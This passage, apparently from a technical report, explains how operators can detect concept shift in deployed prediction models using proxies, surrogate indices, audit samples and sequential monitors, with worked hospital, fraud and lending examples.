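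share of flagged patients with the proxy = 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

When p falls from 60% to 30%, this share falls from 46% to 28%. The 30-point drop in risk produces only an 18-point drop in the proxy, which is harder to tell from chance. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 45 flagged patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, compared with about 16 if it uses confirmed diagnoses. The hospital flags 200 patients a month, so it collects 45 in a week. Monitoring the proxy could raise an alarm after about two weeks, compared with about three months for confirmed diagnoses.

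The next table shows how the same proxy could mislead the hospital.

| | Ill among the flagged | Proxy fires for the ill | Proxy fires for the others | Flagged patients with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Risk falls | 30% | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Proxy gets weaker, risk stays the same | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| Risk falls, proxy fires more often | 30% | 90% | 27% | 46% |
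| Risk falls, proxy computed from the inputs | 30% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

If the share of patients with a positive proxy drops to 28%, the risk may have halved, or the proxy may now miss more ill patients. The share can also stay at 46% after the risk has halved, if the proxy is now positive more often at a given level of risk.

The proxy in the last row is computed from the inputs, so by the two-worlds argument it can't respond to the fall in risk. Solozobov proposes automatic labels as a proxy, including anomaly scores, fixed rules and the model's own confident predictions, and rates their coverage of concept shift as "moderate". That rating is too high for labels computed from the model's own inputs. An alert from a card network is more useful because the network sees payments that the bank doesn't. A blood test is also useful if staff do it after the prediction, but not if its result was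 already one of the model's inputs.

Sanderink proves the same limit on input-based signals for systems that split money among several models according to how well each is working, and adds that a signal based on realised outcomes isn't guaranteed to be reliable either.

### Surrogate endpoints in medical trials

Medical statisticians have studied proxies for decades under the name of surrogate endpoints. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because waiting for deaths would take years. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Prentice proposed the strict criterion that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, this requires the rate of the true endpoint to be independent of the treatment once you know the patient's surrogate history. In the cancer trial, tumour size over time would have to account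 for the treatment's entire effect on survival.

For monitoring, the date T takes the place of the treatment. Write S for the proxy. The criterion becomes

Y independent of T, given X and S

which is Hinder and colleagues' condition for no real drift, with the proxy added to the inputs. A proxy that meets it does the same job as the treatment field in the earlier hospital example.

Molenberghs (2002) points out that the practical version of Prentice's criterion isn't straightforward to verify and is equivalent to his original definition only for yes-or-no endpoints. Mistakes can be serious. Regulators once approved drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they wrongly believed this would reduce deaths.

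Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several proxies into one estimate. They assume two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and contains the treatment and the proxies but no long-term outcomes, and the other contains the proxies and the outcomes but not the treatment. Their method then has three steps:

1. In the data with outcomes, estimate the expected outcome for each combination of proxies and background characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index.
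2. Compute the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

Besides needing a fair experiment, the method assumes surrogacy (Prentice's criterion) and comparability, which means that people with the same proxies and characteristics have the same expected outcome in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were eligible and a control group of 1,040 were not, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later Riverside outcomes and learned the link between early and late results from 13,725 people in three other places.

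| Quarters of early results | Effect on early employment | Effect estimated by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect of 6.4 points. An estimate from early employment alone was nearly twice as large, because the programme's benefit faded. The index accounted for this using data from the other places on how much early employment usually lasts.

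This is good evidence that a proxy can work, but monitoring a model requires more of it. The four places ran the programme in the same period, so the test shows that the link held across places, but not that it lasted over time. The programme's effect is also a difference between two groups, so if the index were five points too high for everyone, the error would cancel out. A monitor compares this month's risk with last year's. If that error had arisen since last year, it would look like a concept shift or hide one.

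The data used by the index can't reveal the problem either. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications until somebody observes the outcomes. They suggest building a library that records which proxies matched the long-term results in many studies. An operator could keep a similar record of past shifts.

### Two different links

For the thousand patients, the proxy still appeared in 70% of the ill and 10% of the others. The surrogate index instead assumes that a patient with the proxy is as likely to be ill as before. Those rates and that assumption can't both hold when the risk halves.

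Before the change, 91% of flagged patients with the proxy were ill, and 33% of those without it. If the hospital applied these old shares to the new month, it would estimate

0.28 · 91% + 0.72 · 33% ≈ 50%

when the true figure is 30%. The estimate falls, so it would still give a warning, but it shows only a third of the drop.

Which link is more likely to last depends on how the proxy arises. Fraud causes disputes, so the share of frauds that customers dispute may stay stable while fraud becomes more or less common. Solving 0.1 + 0.6p = 0.28 then gives the correct rate, 30%. A missed payment is a step towards default, and the chance that a borrower who misses one will default may be the stable quantity, which suits the index. An operator who isn't sure which link has held can't tell whether a proxy rate of 28% means a true risk of 30% or 50%, so it is better to treat the proxy as an alarm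 than as a measurement.

An unrecorded factor that affects both the proxy and the outcome can break either link. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change to a product increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) presents an alternative method because the surrogate index has limits when such factors are present.

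### What companies found when the outcomes arrived

Companies that run online experiments face the same delay, but they can check their proxies once the long-term results come in. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared proxies with long-term results for 1,098 versions of the product at Netflix, using the first 14 days of a measure to predict the effect on that measure at day 63. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls the simplest form of this an "autosurrogate".

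The conclusions from 14 days agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the early results identified only 79% of the versions with a clearly positive effect at 63 days in one comparison, and 65% in another. Overall agreement was probably high because many versions had no clear effect, which makes it easy for two methods to agree. The 79% and 65% figures matter more for a monitor because they measure how often the proxy catches a real change.

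*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, estimates of a treatment's average effect based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the realised revenue. Using early revenue directly, without an index, to choose which customers to target did not detectably beat the existing policy. As with the job-training programme, the early signal was useful only after the researchers had learned how it related to the later outcome.

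### Missed payments and disputes

Suppose 5% of a lender's loans default within a year. Of the borrowers who default, 40% miss a payment in the first three months, and so do 2% of the others. The share of loans with an early missed payment is then 3.9%. If the default risk rises to 8% for borrowers with the same scores, that share rises to 5.0%.

Detecting this change with the proxy takes about 1,950 loans, compared with about 380 using the true outcomes, because the proxy moves by only 1.1 points. The lender needs two months to make that many loans and three more to see the early payments, so the alarm comes after about five months, compared with more than twelve using defaults alone.

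The timing of missed payments can also change. If borrowers use savings to keep up at first, the share of eventual defaulters who miss an early payment might fall from 40% to 26%. The rate of early missed payments would then stay at 3.9% while defaults rose to 8%. Solozobov describes methods that estimate final outcomes from the labels that arrive first, and warns that these methods assume labels keep arriving in the same pattern. The methods also assume that early outcomes resemble late ones.

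Disputes have the same weakness. In the earlier fraud example, deceived customers took longer to complain. Customers may also dispute honest payments, perhaps because they don't recognise the shop's name on the statement.

According to Solozobov, the payment company Stripe uses two early signs that its fraud model is getting worse: disputes and signals from 3-D Secure, a step in which the cardholder's bank checks the customer's identity. This account is second-hand and includes no error rates. It lists the availability of these signals as "120+ days", which is early only compared with fraud cases that take longer to settle.

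### Reviewers and clinicians

When people check a model's decisions, their reversals are available within hours and can reveal a concept shift if the reviewer learns something that isn't in the inputs, for example by phoning the customer or examining the patient. A reviewer who reads the same record as the model and judges it by last year's experience will reverse the same decisions after the shift as before it.

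Clinicians' overrides often meet that condition, because the clinician has seen the patient. But an override also depends on whether the clinician takes the alert seriously. Suppose clinicians override 10% of alerts for ill patients and 80% for healthy ones.

| | Before | The risk halves | Staff tire of the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Ill among them | 120 | 60 | 120 |
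| Overrides for ill patients | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| Overrides for healthy patients | 64 | 112 | 64 |
| All overrides | 76 | 118 | 118 |

Overrides rise from 76 to 118 in both later columns. In one, the model has got worse and clinicians are right to overrule it more often. In the other, the model works as well as before, but staff now dismiss 45% of the alerts for ill patients. In the second case, an operator who treated overrides as labels would retrain or switch off a working model. The opposite error, keeping a model that has got worse, can happen when staff stop reading alerts. Unanswered alerts may not count as overrides, so the override rate falls.

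Comparing an alert with others on the same ward can help, because staff who are tired of alerts in general will probably override more of the unrelated ones too. Solozobov groups overrides, complaints and the volume of manual reviews as "operational process proxies". These tend to lag by days or weeks, and they also change with staffing, season and policy. The study defines this group but leaves testing it to future work, and its ratings of how well each group covers concept shift are the author's own judgement.

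### Totals that nobody can match to cases

Sometimes an operator knows how many events happened but not to whom. A ward may report its monthly deaths while the risk scores are stored in another system without patient names. This total counts true outcomes, so it contains information beyond the inputs. The operator can compare it with the sum of the predicted risks, as in the observed-to-expected ratio for the Covid-19 scores.

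Suppose the outcome for the thousand patients is death in hospital.

| | Before | Risk falls among the flagged | Risk falls among the flagged and rises among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Deaths among the 800 others | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| All deaths | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| Predicted deaths | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 82% | 76% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

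A drop from 160 deaths to 100 is about five standard errors, so it would show up in the total within a month. The total doesn't change in the last column, where the model does worst. This could happen if a new treatment helped the highest-risk patients while an infection spread among the rest.

The total misses the change because it adds up the changes in risk with their signs:

change in the death rate = Σₓ P(x) · (new risk at x − old risk at x)

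Here that is 0.2 · (−0.3) + 0.8 · 0.075 = 0. But both changes go against the model's predictions, so accuracy falls by 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.075 = 0.12, from 88% to 76%.

Splitting the total can undo some of the cancelling. Suppose ward A has 300 of the patients, 150 of them flagged, and ward B has the other 700, 50 of them flagged. Deaths in ward A would fall from about 98 to 64, and deaths in ward B would rise from about 63 to 96. If a flagged patient has the same risk in both wards, and so does an unflagged one, the hospital can even work out the two new risks:

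- Ward A: 150a + 150b = 63.75
- Ward B: 50a + 650b = 96.25

The solution is a = 30% for flagged patients and b = 12.5% for the others. With only two wards, the hospital can't check the assumption that the risks are the same in both. A third ward would allow a check, since its deaths should fit the same two risks. Splitting helps only if the wards have different shares of flagged patients, because two wards with the same share would each show no change in deaths.

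Totals also depend on what staff count. If they count only deaths on the ward and the hospital starts sending patients home earlier, some deaths will go uncounted, and the recorded death rate will fall even though patients are no safer.

### Part of the outcome as a proxy

In some problems the outcome builds up over time, and its first part can serve as the proxy. Sanderink tried this with a model that ranks up to 100 US shares by their expected return over the next 20 trading days, relative to a technology-heavy fund. The usual monitor compares the predicted order of the shares with the actual order after the 20 days. Sanderink's early monitor makes the same comparison after five days, smooths the results and raises an alarm when the accumulated shortfall passes a limit.

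The five-day returns are available 15 days sooner, and they depend on what the market does after the prediction, so they aren't a function of the inputs. Sanderink defined a break as the start of a period in which the model's rankings became unusually poor, and measured how well each monitor identified such periods between 2016 and 2025. The early monitor's AUROC was 0.796, and the slower one's was 0.714.

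In the development period, 21 breaks occurred with no visible change in the inputs beforehand. At the same false alarm rate, the early monitor detected 10 of them and the slower monitor detected 5. On the breaks that both detected, of which there were at most five, the early monitor's median lead was 25 trading days. Its 15-day head start explains only part of that lead. The rest probably comes from the slower monitor's heavier smoothing, which an operator could reduce without a proxy.

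A monitor that used only changes in the inputs and scores had an AUROC of 0.393 around these breaks, which is worse than chance. Sanderink acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because a break belongs to this group only if that monitor had shown no earlier rise. The five-day returns were not used to sort the breaks, so their result is fairer. Where the inputs had changed first, the early monitor did no better than the slower one.

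These results come from a historical simulation by one author, without live trading. Sanderink tuned the early monitor on the development period that contains the 21 breaks, and it still missed 11 of them. In the final 14 months, which Sanderink did not use for tuning, its AUROC was 0.775 against 0.685, but that period is too short to support firm conclusions.

An early signal could also stop predicting the full outcome. If shares that rise in the first week began to fall back over the next three, the model's ranking might look right after five trading days but wrong after 20.

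### When the model changes its own proxy

A model's decisions can change the proxy that an operator uses to judge it. The simplest case is the bank that blocks all flagged payments and so receives no disputes about them. In a hospital, an alert may prompt staff to order more blood tests. If the proxy is a positive test, flagged patients will then meet it more often, whether or not they are ill. This can produce the 46% in the table's fourth row, where the risk has halved but the proxy hasn't changed.

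The effect is stronger when someone has a reason to improve the proxy. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. The link may hold for informative advertisements, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. They suggest adding time spent on the website as another proxy to reduce the error. A lender that rewards staff for preventing early missed payments could have a similar problem if staff moved the first due dates.

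Withholding the model's output from a random group, where that is acceptable, keeps the proxy in that group free of the model's influence. Using several proxies that fail for different reasons also gives some protection. If disputes rise while complaints and reversals stay the same, Solozobov advises increasing manual review or verifying a sample of recent decisions sooner, instead of assuming that either signal is right.

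Even a proxy that nobody interferes with needs regular checks against true outcomes, and those checks are always out of date. When diagnoses take 90 days, the hospital can confirm that the proxy caught 70% of ill patients three months ago, but not that it does so now. To shorten that delay, the hospital has to get confirmed diagnoses sooner for some recent patients.

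## How many labels make the change detectable

A hospital that wants early diagnoses for recent patients can pay for them, for example by asking a specialist to examine some of this week's cases. These cases form an audit sample, which is a set of recent cases chosen for checking against the true outcome. The number of cases needed depends mainly on how large a change the hospital wants to detect, and hardly at all on how many patients the model scores.

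### From 12% errors to 18%

The concept shift raised the model's error rate on the thousand patients from 12% to 18%. Suppose the hospital draws n recent patients at random, finds out their diagnoses and counts the wrong predictions. If the true error rate is p, the share of errors in the sample scatters around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The test raises an alarm when that share exceeds a limit. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the old rate p₀. For an 80% chance of detection, it has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below the new rate p₁. Both hold at once when

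n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

With rates of 12% and 18%, the numerator is 0.858 and the difference is 0.06, so n is 205. A sample of that size contains about 25 errors before the change and 37 after it, and the alarm goes off at 33. Small changes take many labels to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Error rate after the change | Random labels for an 80% chance of detection |
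|---|---|
| 13% | 6,684 |
| 15% | 775 |
| 18% | 205 |
| 24% | 56 |

These counts assume that the hospital knows the old error rate exactly. If it must estimate that rate from an old sample of the same size, it needs 437 patients from each period. The counts also assume a single test. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that tests monthly needs about 390 labels a month to keep the yearly chance of one at 5%.

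A cleverer test could do with fewer than 205 labels, but there is a floor, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives it. For two error rates it is

kl(p₁, p₀) = p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

This is the average evidence that one label provides for the new rate over the old one when the new rate is true. For 18% and 12%, it is only 0.0151. A test turns all n labels into a single answer, alarm or no alarm, and processing data can't add evidence to it. An alarm that goes off 80% of the time after the change and 5% of the time before it requires evidence of kl(0.80, 0.05), or 1.91. Therefore

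n ≥ kl(0.80, 0.05) / kl(0.18, 0.12) ≈ 127

A test that uses only whether each sampled prediction was right needs at least 127 random labels to detect the change. The same inequality applies to unlabelled inputs. Under pure concept shift, the divergence between the input distributions before and after the change is zero, so no number of unlabelled inputs is enough.

### Which patients to label

Among flagged patients, the error rate rose from 40% to 70%, a much larger change than the overall one. If the hospital checks only these patients, the formula gives 16 labels. That formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for so few cases. An exact calculation gives 19. The alarm goes off if at least 12 of the 19 flags are false, which happens 3.5% of the time before the change and 82% after it. Using 20 labels slightly lowers the chance of detection, to 77%, because the minimum number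 of false flags must be a whole number.

Labelling only flagged patients works because the change happened there. Suppose instead that the risk among the 800 unflagged patients rises from 5% to 12.5%. The overall error rate again goes from 12% to 18%, but the risk among flagged patients stays the same, so diagnosing all of them would not reveal the change. About 73 labels from unflagged patients would reveal it.

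Detecting a change among unflagged payments takes far more labels because fraud is rare there. In the earlier example, fraudsters who persuaded customers to pay raised the share of frauds among unflagged payments from 0.02% to 0.1%. The formula gives about 3,900 labels, but a sample of that size would contain, on average, less than one fraud before the change and about four after it, and the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate for counts that low. An exact calculation gives about 5,500 randomly chosen payments, with an alarm if at least four are frauds. At ten minutes a payment, investigators would need over 900 hours. They might also mistake some of the frauds for honest payments, because the customers themselves believe those payments are honest.

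### Aiming labels at likely errors

To save labels, an operator can check more of the cases that the model probably got wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide recent cases into groups and draw likely errors more often within each group. They then correct for the uneven draw:

estimated error = Σⱼ wⱼ · (average of z · p / q over the labels in group j)

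Here wⱼ is the group's share of all cases, and z is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The ratio p / q is the chance of drawing a case under even sampling divided by the chance the operator gave it. As with the released payments, the estimate is unbiased only if every case that might be an error has some chance of being selected.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on fixed test sets and compared its mean squared error with that of plain random sampling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was nine times as efficient with 100 labels, so it needed about a ninth of the labels for the same precision. The gain was smaller on breast cancer records (1.65 times with 50 labels) and credit defaults (1.42 times with 500). On a second set of digits, importance sampling without the groups did better than the full method, with a gain of 3.4 times compared with 2.2. They warn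 that the gain can disappear when the selection matches the real errors poorly, and a concept shift can cause that mismatch.

Suppose the bank puts half its labels on the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged payments and half on the rest. At first, 18 of the 20 missed frauds a day are in the top tenth. The 80 new frauds look like ordinary payments, so they are spread evenly.

| Unflagged payments, per day | Before | After |
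|---|---|---|
| Frauds in the top tenth by score | 18 | 26 |
| Frauds in the other nine tenths | 2 | 74 |
| Efficiency compared with random labels | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The estimate stays unbiased but is now noisier than one from random labels. If the bank labelled only the top tenth, it would need about 20,000 labels to detect the change, compared with 5,500 random ones. A model's scores are a good guide to the mistakes it made before a concept shift, but they may not reveal the new mistakes the shift creates.

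*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method that chooses which cases to label based on the errors found in earlier labels. It targets changes confined to a small part of the input space, which averages hide. For example, if the risk rose from 5% to 80% for only 16 of the 800 unflagged patients, the hospital would need about 1,400 random labels from that group to detect the change. If it knew which 16 to check, three labels would be enough.

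Pyeon and colleagues' method uses some of each period's labels near old cases with large errors and the rest in areas that nobody has checked for a long time. If labels in the unchecked areas reveal a new problem, the method then concentrates labels around it. It tracks running averages of the largest errors and of the spread of the errors, and either can trigger an alarm. They report better detection with fewer labels on synthetic data and on British electricity prices. Because the method favors areas with large errors, the error rate among its labels overstates the overall rate, so an operator still needs a random sample to measure how much worse the model has become.

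### Adding the model's guesses to a few labels

Prediction-powered inference leaves the choice of cases random and uses unlabelled cases to reduce the noise. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled dataset with a large one that a model has labelled, in a way that still gives valid confidence intervals. For an error rate, let g(x) be a guess at the chance that the prediction for x is wrong, and z the true error as before. Then

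estimate = (average of g over all recent cases) + (average of z − g over the labelled cases)

For the thousand patients, g is 40% for flagged patients and 5% for the others. The first average is 12% both before and after the concept shift because it depends only on the inputs. After the shift, 70% of the flagged predictions are wrong instead of 40%, so the second average is 0.2 · 0.3, or six points, and the estimate is 18%. The whole change comes from the true labels, and the guesses only remove the noise from drawing a few too many or too few flagged patients.

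That noise is a modest part of the total. With plenty of unlabelled patients, the hospital needs 153 labels instead of 205 if the risk changed among flagged patients, and 175 if it changed among the others. A later version, PPI++, scales the guesses by a tuning parameter so that bad guesses don't make the estimate noisier than using the labels alone.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to continuous monitoring. The method uses a few true labels and many synthetic ones to compute a lower limit on the model's average error since deployment. The alarm goes off when that limit exceeds the original error by more than the operator tolerates. The bound on false alarms requires no assumptions about the shift.

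### Monitors that follow each label

An operator who checks after every label can stop as soon as the evidence is strong, but frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents sequential tests that account for these repeated checks. The tests are designed not to flag shifts that leave the model's performance intact, and they work when only some labels arrive or when labels arrive late in batches.

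*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures evidence differently. The monitor scores each new labelled case by how badly the prediction fits the outcome, for example by the size of the error. It ranks that score among the scores of older cases, which gives a p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor places imaginary bets against an even spread and raises an alarm when its winnings pass a limit. With a limit of 100 times the starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

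They add a weight to each older case based on how much more or less common its inputs have become, so that a harmless change in the mix of patients doesn't set off the alarm. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If only the first monitor raises an alarm, they diagnose a concept shift.

Under concept shift, the weights hardly reduce the number of labels needed. On three datasets, the weighted monitor detected the shift after 116, 190 and 173 cases on average, and the unweighted one after 115, 192 and 170. This makes sense because the weights are all close to 1 when the inputs haven't changed. Both versions needed less than a third as many cases as the comparable test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which took between 475 and 813. All these monitors receive the true label of every case.

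Oda re-implemented the weighted monitor, and it detected change after only 34 to 51 cases on one artificial stream. On another, after tuning to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five concept shifts. It also raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every limit Oda tried. Prinster and colleagues' code might do better, but a delay of about 100 to 200 cases clearly does not hold for every shift.

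Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a single-author preprint, works out what continuous monitoring costs when labels are scarce. Suppose the chance of a false alarm in the first m cases must not exceed m/A. Then the average delay in the worst case is, to a first approximation, at least

ln(A) / kl(r, τ) + 1/b

cases. Here r is the new error rate, τ is the highest acceptable one, and b is the share of cases that the operator labels while the model is working properly. If A is one million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 cases is at most 1%. Detecting a rise from an acceptable 12% to 18% then takes about 916 cases, even if the operator labels every one. If the operator normally labels 1%, the term 1/b adds 100 cases of waiting for the next label.

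A monitor that reads the inputs can avoid the extra wait when they change by starting to label immediately. Cao proves that no such monitor can avoid it when the inputs stay the same. In a test on US census data, Cao changed whether a model's income predictions counted as errors and left the inputs unchanged. The table shows the average number of cases until the alarm over 500 runs, with the number of runs without an alarm in brackets. Each run without an alarm counts as 200,000 cases.

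| Normal labelling rate | Past labels decide when to label | Inputs decide when to label | Both, sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,906 (0) | 136,060 (153) | 9,614 (0) |
| 0.2% | 18,957 (0) | 193,622 (458) | 41,934 (4) |

The input-triggered monitor detected some of the changes only because its trigger sometimes goes off by chance. When a harmful shift changed the inputs, the monitor detected it 3.4 to 19.5 times as fast as the best monitor that used only past labels, across this task and one on travel times. It also uses labels unnecessarily when input changes are harmless. When Cao moved the income model from California to the District of Columbia, the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but the monitor still queried more than 99% of the labels.

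### Changes that labels can miss

Even with every label, a monitor can miss a concept shift if it reduces each case to a single number. Theorem 3 by Hinder and colleagues shows this for monitors that track a model's error rate. It covers yes-or-no classifiers with finite VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For any set of more than 4(d + 1) distinct inputs, there is a concept shift on those inputs that changes neither the best classifier of this type nor its error rate.

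The proof is a counting argument. A set of m inputs has 2ᵐ possible labellings. The classifiers can produce at most (em/d)ᵈ different sets of answers on those inputs, where e is about 2.718, and each can make between 0 and m errors. When m is large enough, there are more labellings than combinations of classifier and error count, so two different labellings must share the same best classifier and the same number of errors. The drift is a switch from one of these labellings to the other.

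In a small example, patients fall into three equally common age groups, and a model can predict a disease only by flagging everyone above some age. At first only middle-aged patients have the disease, and later only young patients do. Flagging nobody is wrong for a third of patients in both periods, and no age limit does better. Monitoring the error rate would show no change, but sorting the same labels by age would reveal the shift immediately.

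The theorem also covers false alarms. If the inputs move to a region that the classifier fits badly, its error rate changes although P(Y|X) has not, and a monitor would wrongly report a concept shift.

Hinder and colleagues tested error-based detectors on streams with known changes. Each stream had six blocks of 250 cases, and P(Y|X) changed once. On electricity price data, the detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.73. On SEA, an artificial stream, none scored above 0.19. One detector averaged more than five false alarms in the seven half-blocks where nothing had changed.

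The number of labels is probably part of the problem. An alarm counted as correct only within 125 cases of the change, and by the sample-size formula, 125 labels are enough to detect a rise from 12% to about 20%, but not to 18%. Hinder and colleagues also tried ShapeDD, which compares distributions instead of errors. It scored 0.35 on SEA, higher than all the others. But the inputs in these streams changed at the same moment as P(Y|X), so the result doesn't show how well monitoring the inputs would work under pure concept shift.

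Monitors like Prinster and colleagues' can also miss a very large shift. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs one that leaves the monitors' p-values evenly spread. X and Y follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and their averages move from (0, 0) to (20, 10). This changes the distribution of X but leaves Y given X exactly the same, so it is a covariate shift, although the title suggests a concept shift. The prediction intervals remain valid and no wider than before, so the undetected shift does not harm the predictions. When the averages moved to (2, 2) instead, which does change Y given X, the monitor's winnings passed 10²⁵⁵.

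A second paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), does cover concept shift. It shows that no monitor of this type can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its scores the same. In one demonstration, the score was a digit classifier's highest confidence, which needs no label. When the digits were replaced with handwritten letters chosen to have matching scores, the monitor did not detect the change.

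A monitor that scores each prediction by the size of its error ignores the error's direction. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure for equal numbers of men and women, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mm Hg. Later, every man's pressure is above the prediction and every woman's is below it, but the sizes of the errors are distributed as before. The predictions are now about 8 mm Hg too low for men and 8 too high for women on average. The distributions of inputs and scores haven't changed, so the monitor raises no alarm even with every label. Averaging the signed errors separately for men and women would reveal the change with labels for fewer than ten men.

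### What rules ask for

Rules on deployed models cover real outcomes in general terms. In model-risk guidance issued in 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. US regulations require makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a model's error rate can rise without any such event. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime.

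None of these texts sets a sample size, and a small check can satisfy their wording but detect little. With 20 random labels and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, a check has about a 14% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 12% to 18%.

### A mixed audit sample

The hospital doesn't know in advance which patients' risks will change, so it can test flagged and unflagged patients separately, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% each to keep the total below 5%. The table compares this with the other designs, using the sample-size formula and an 80% chance of detection.

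| Design | Errors among the flagged rise from 40% to 70% | Errors among the others rise from 5% to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, one overall error rate | 205 | 205 |
| Random patients, with the model's guesses added | 153 | 175 |
| Only flagged patients | 16 | No number is enough |
| Only unflagged patients | No number is enough | 73 |
| 21 flagged and 89 unflagged patients, tested separately | 110 | 110 |

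Exact calculations raise the sample size for the last design to 22 flagged and 108 unflagged patients. The total of 130 is still well below 205. Flagged patients make up about the same share of this sample as of all patients, so the reduction comes from analyzing the two groups separately. A hospital that already has a random sample can do this without any new labels.

Extra labels for flagged cases matter when flags are rare. The bank flags 200 of its 100,000 payments a day. It needs labels for about 43 flagged payments to detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of flags that are frauds, and for about 6,700 unflagged payments to detect the fivefold rise in fraud among them. A random sample of that total size would contain only about 13 flagged payments. The bank has to release the flagged payments it checks because a blocked payment has no outcome.

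Both samples have to be random within their group, and the labels have to follow the current definition of the outcome. An operator can keep a separate reserve of labels for following up clusters of errors and alarms from input monitors. The reserve needs a cap, or a harmless change in the inputs could use up the whole budget, as in the District of Columbia. The reserve also takes labels away from the random samples. In Cao's income test, sharing the budget between the two triggers roughly doubled the time to detect a concept shift with unchanged inputs.
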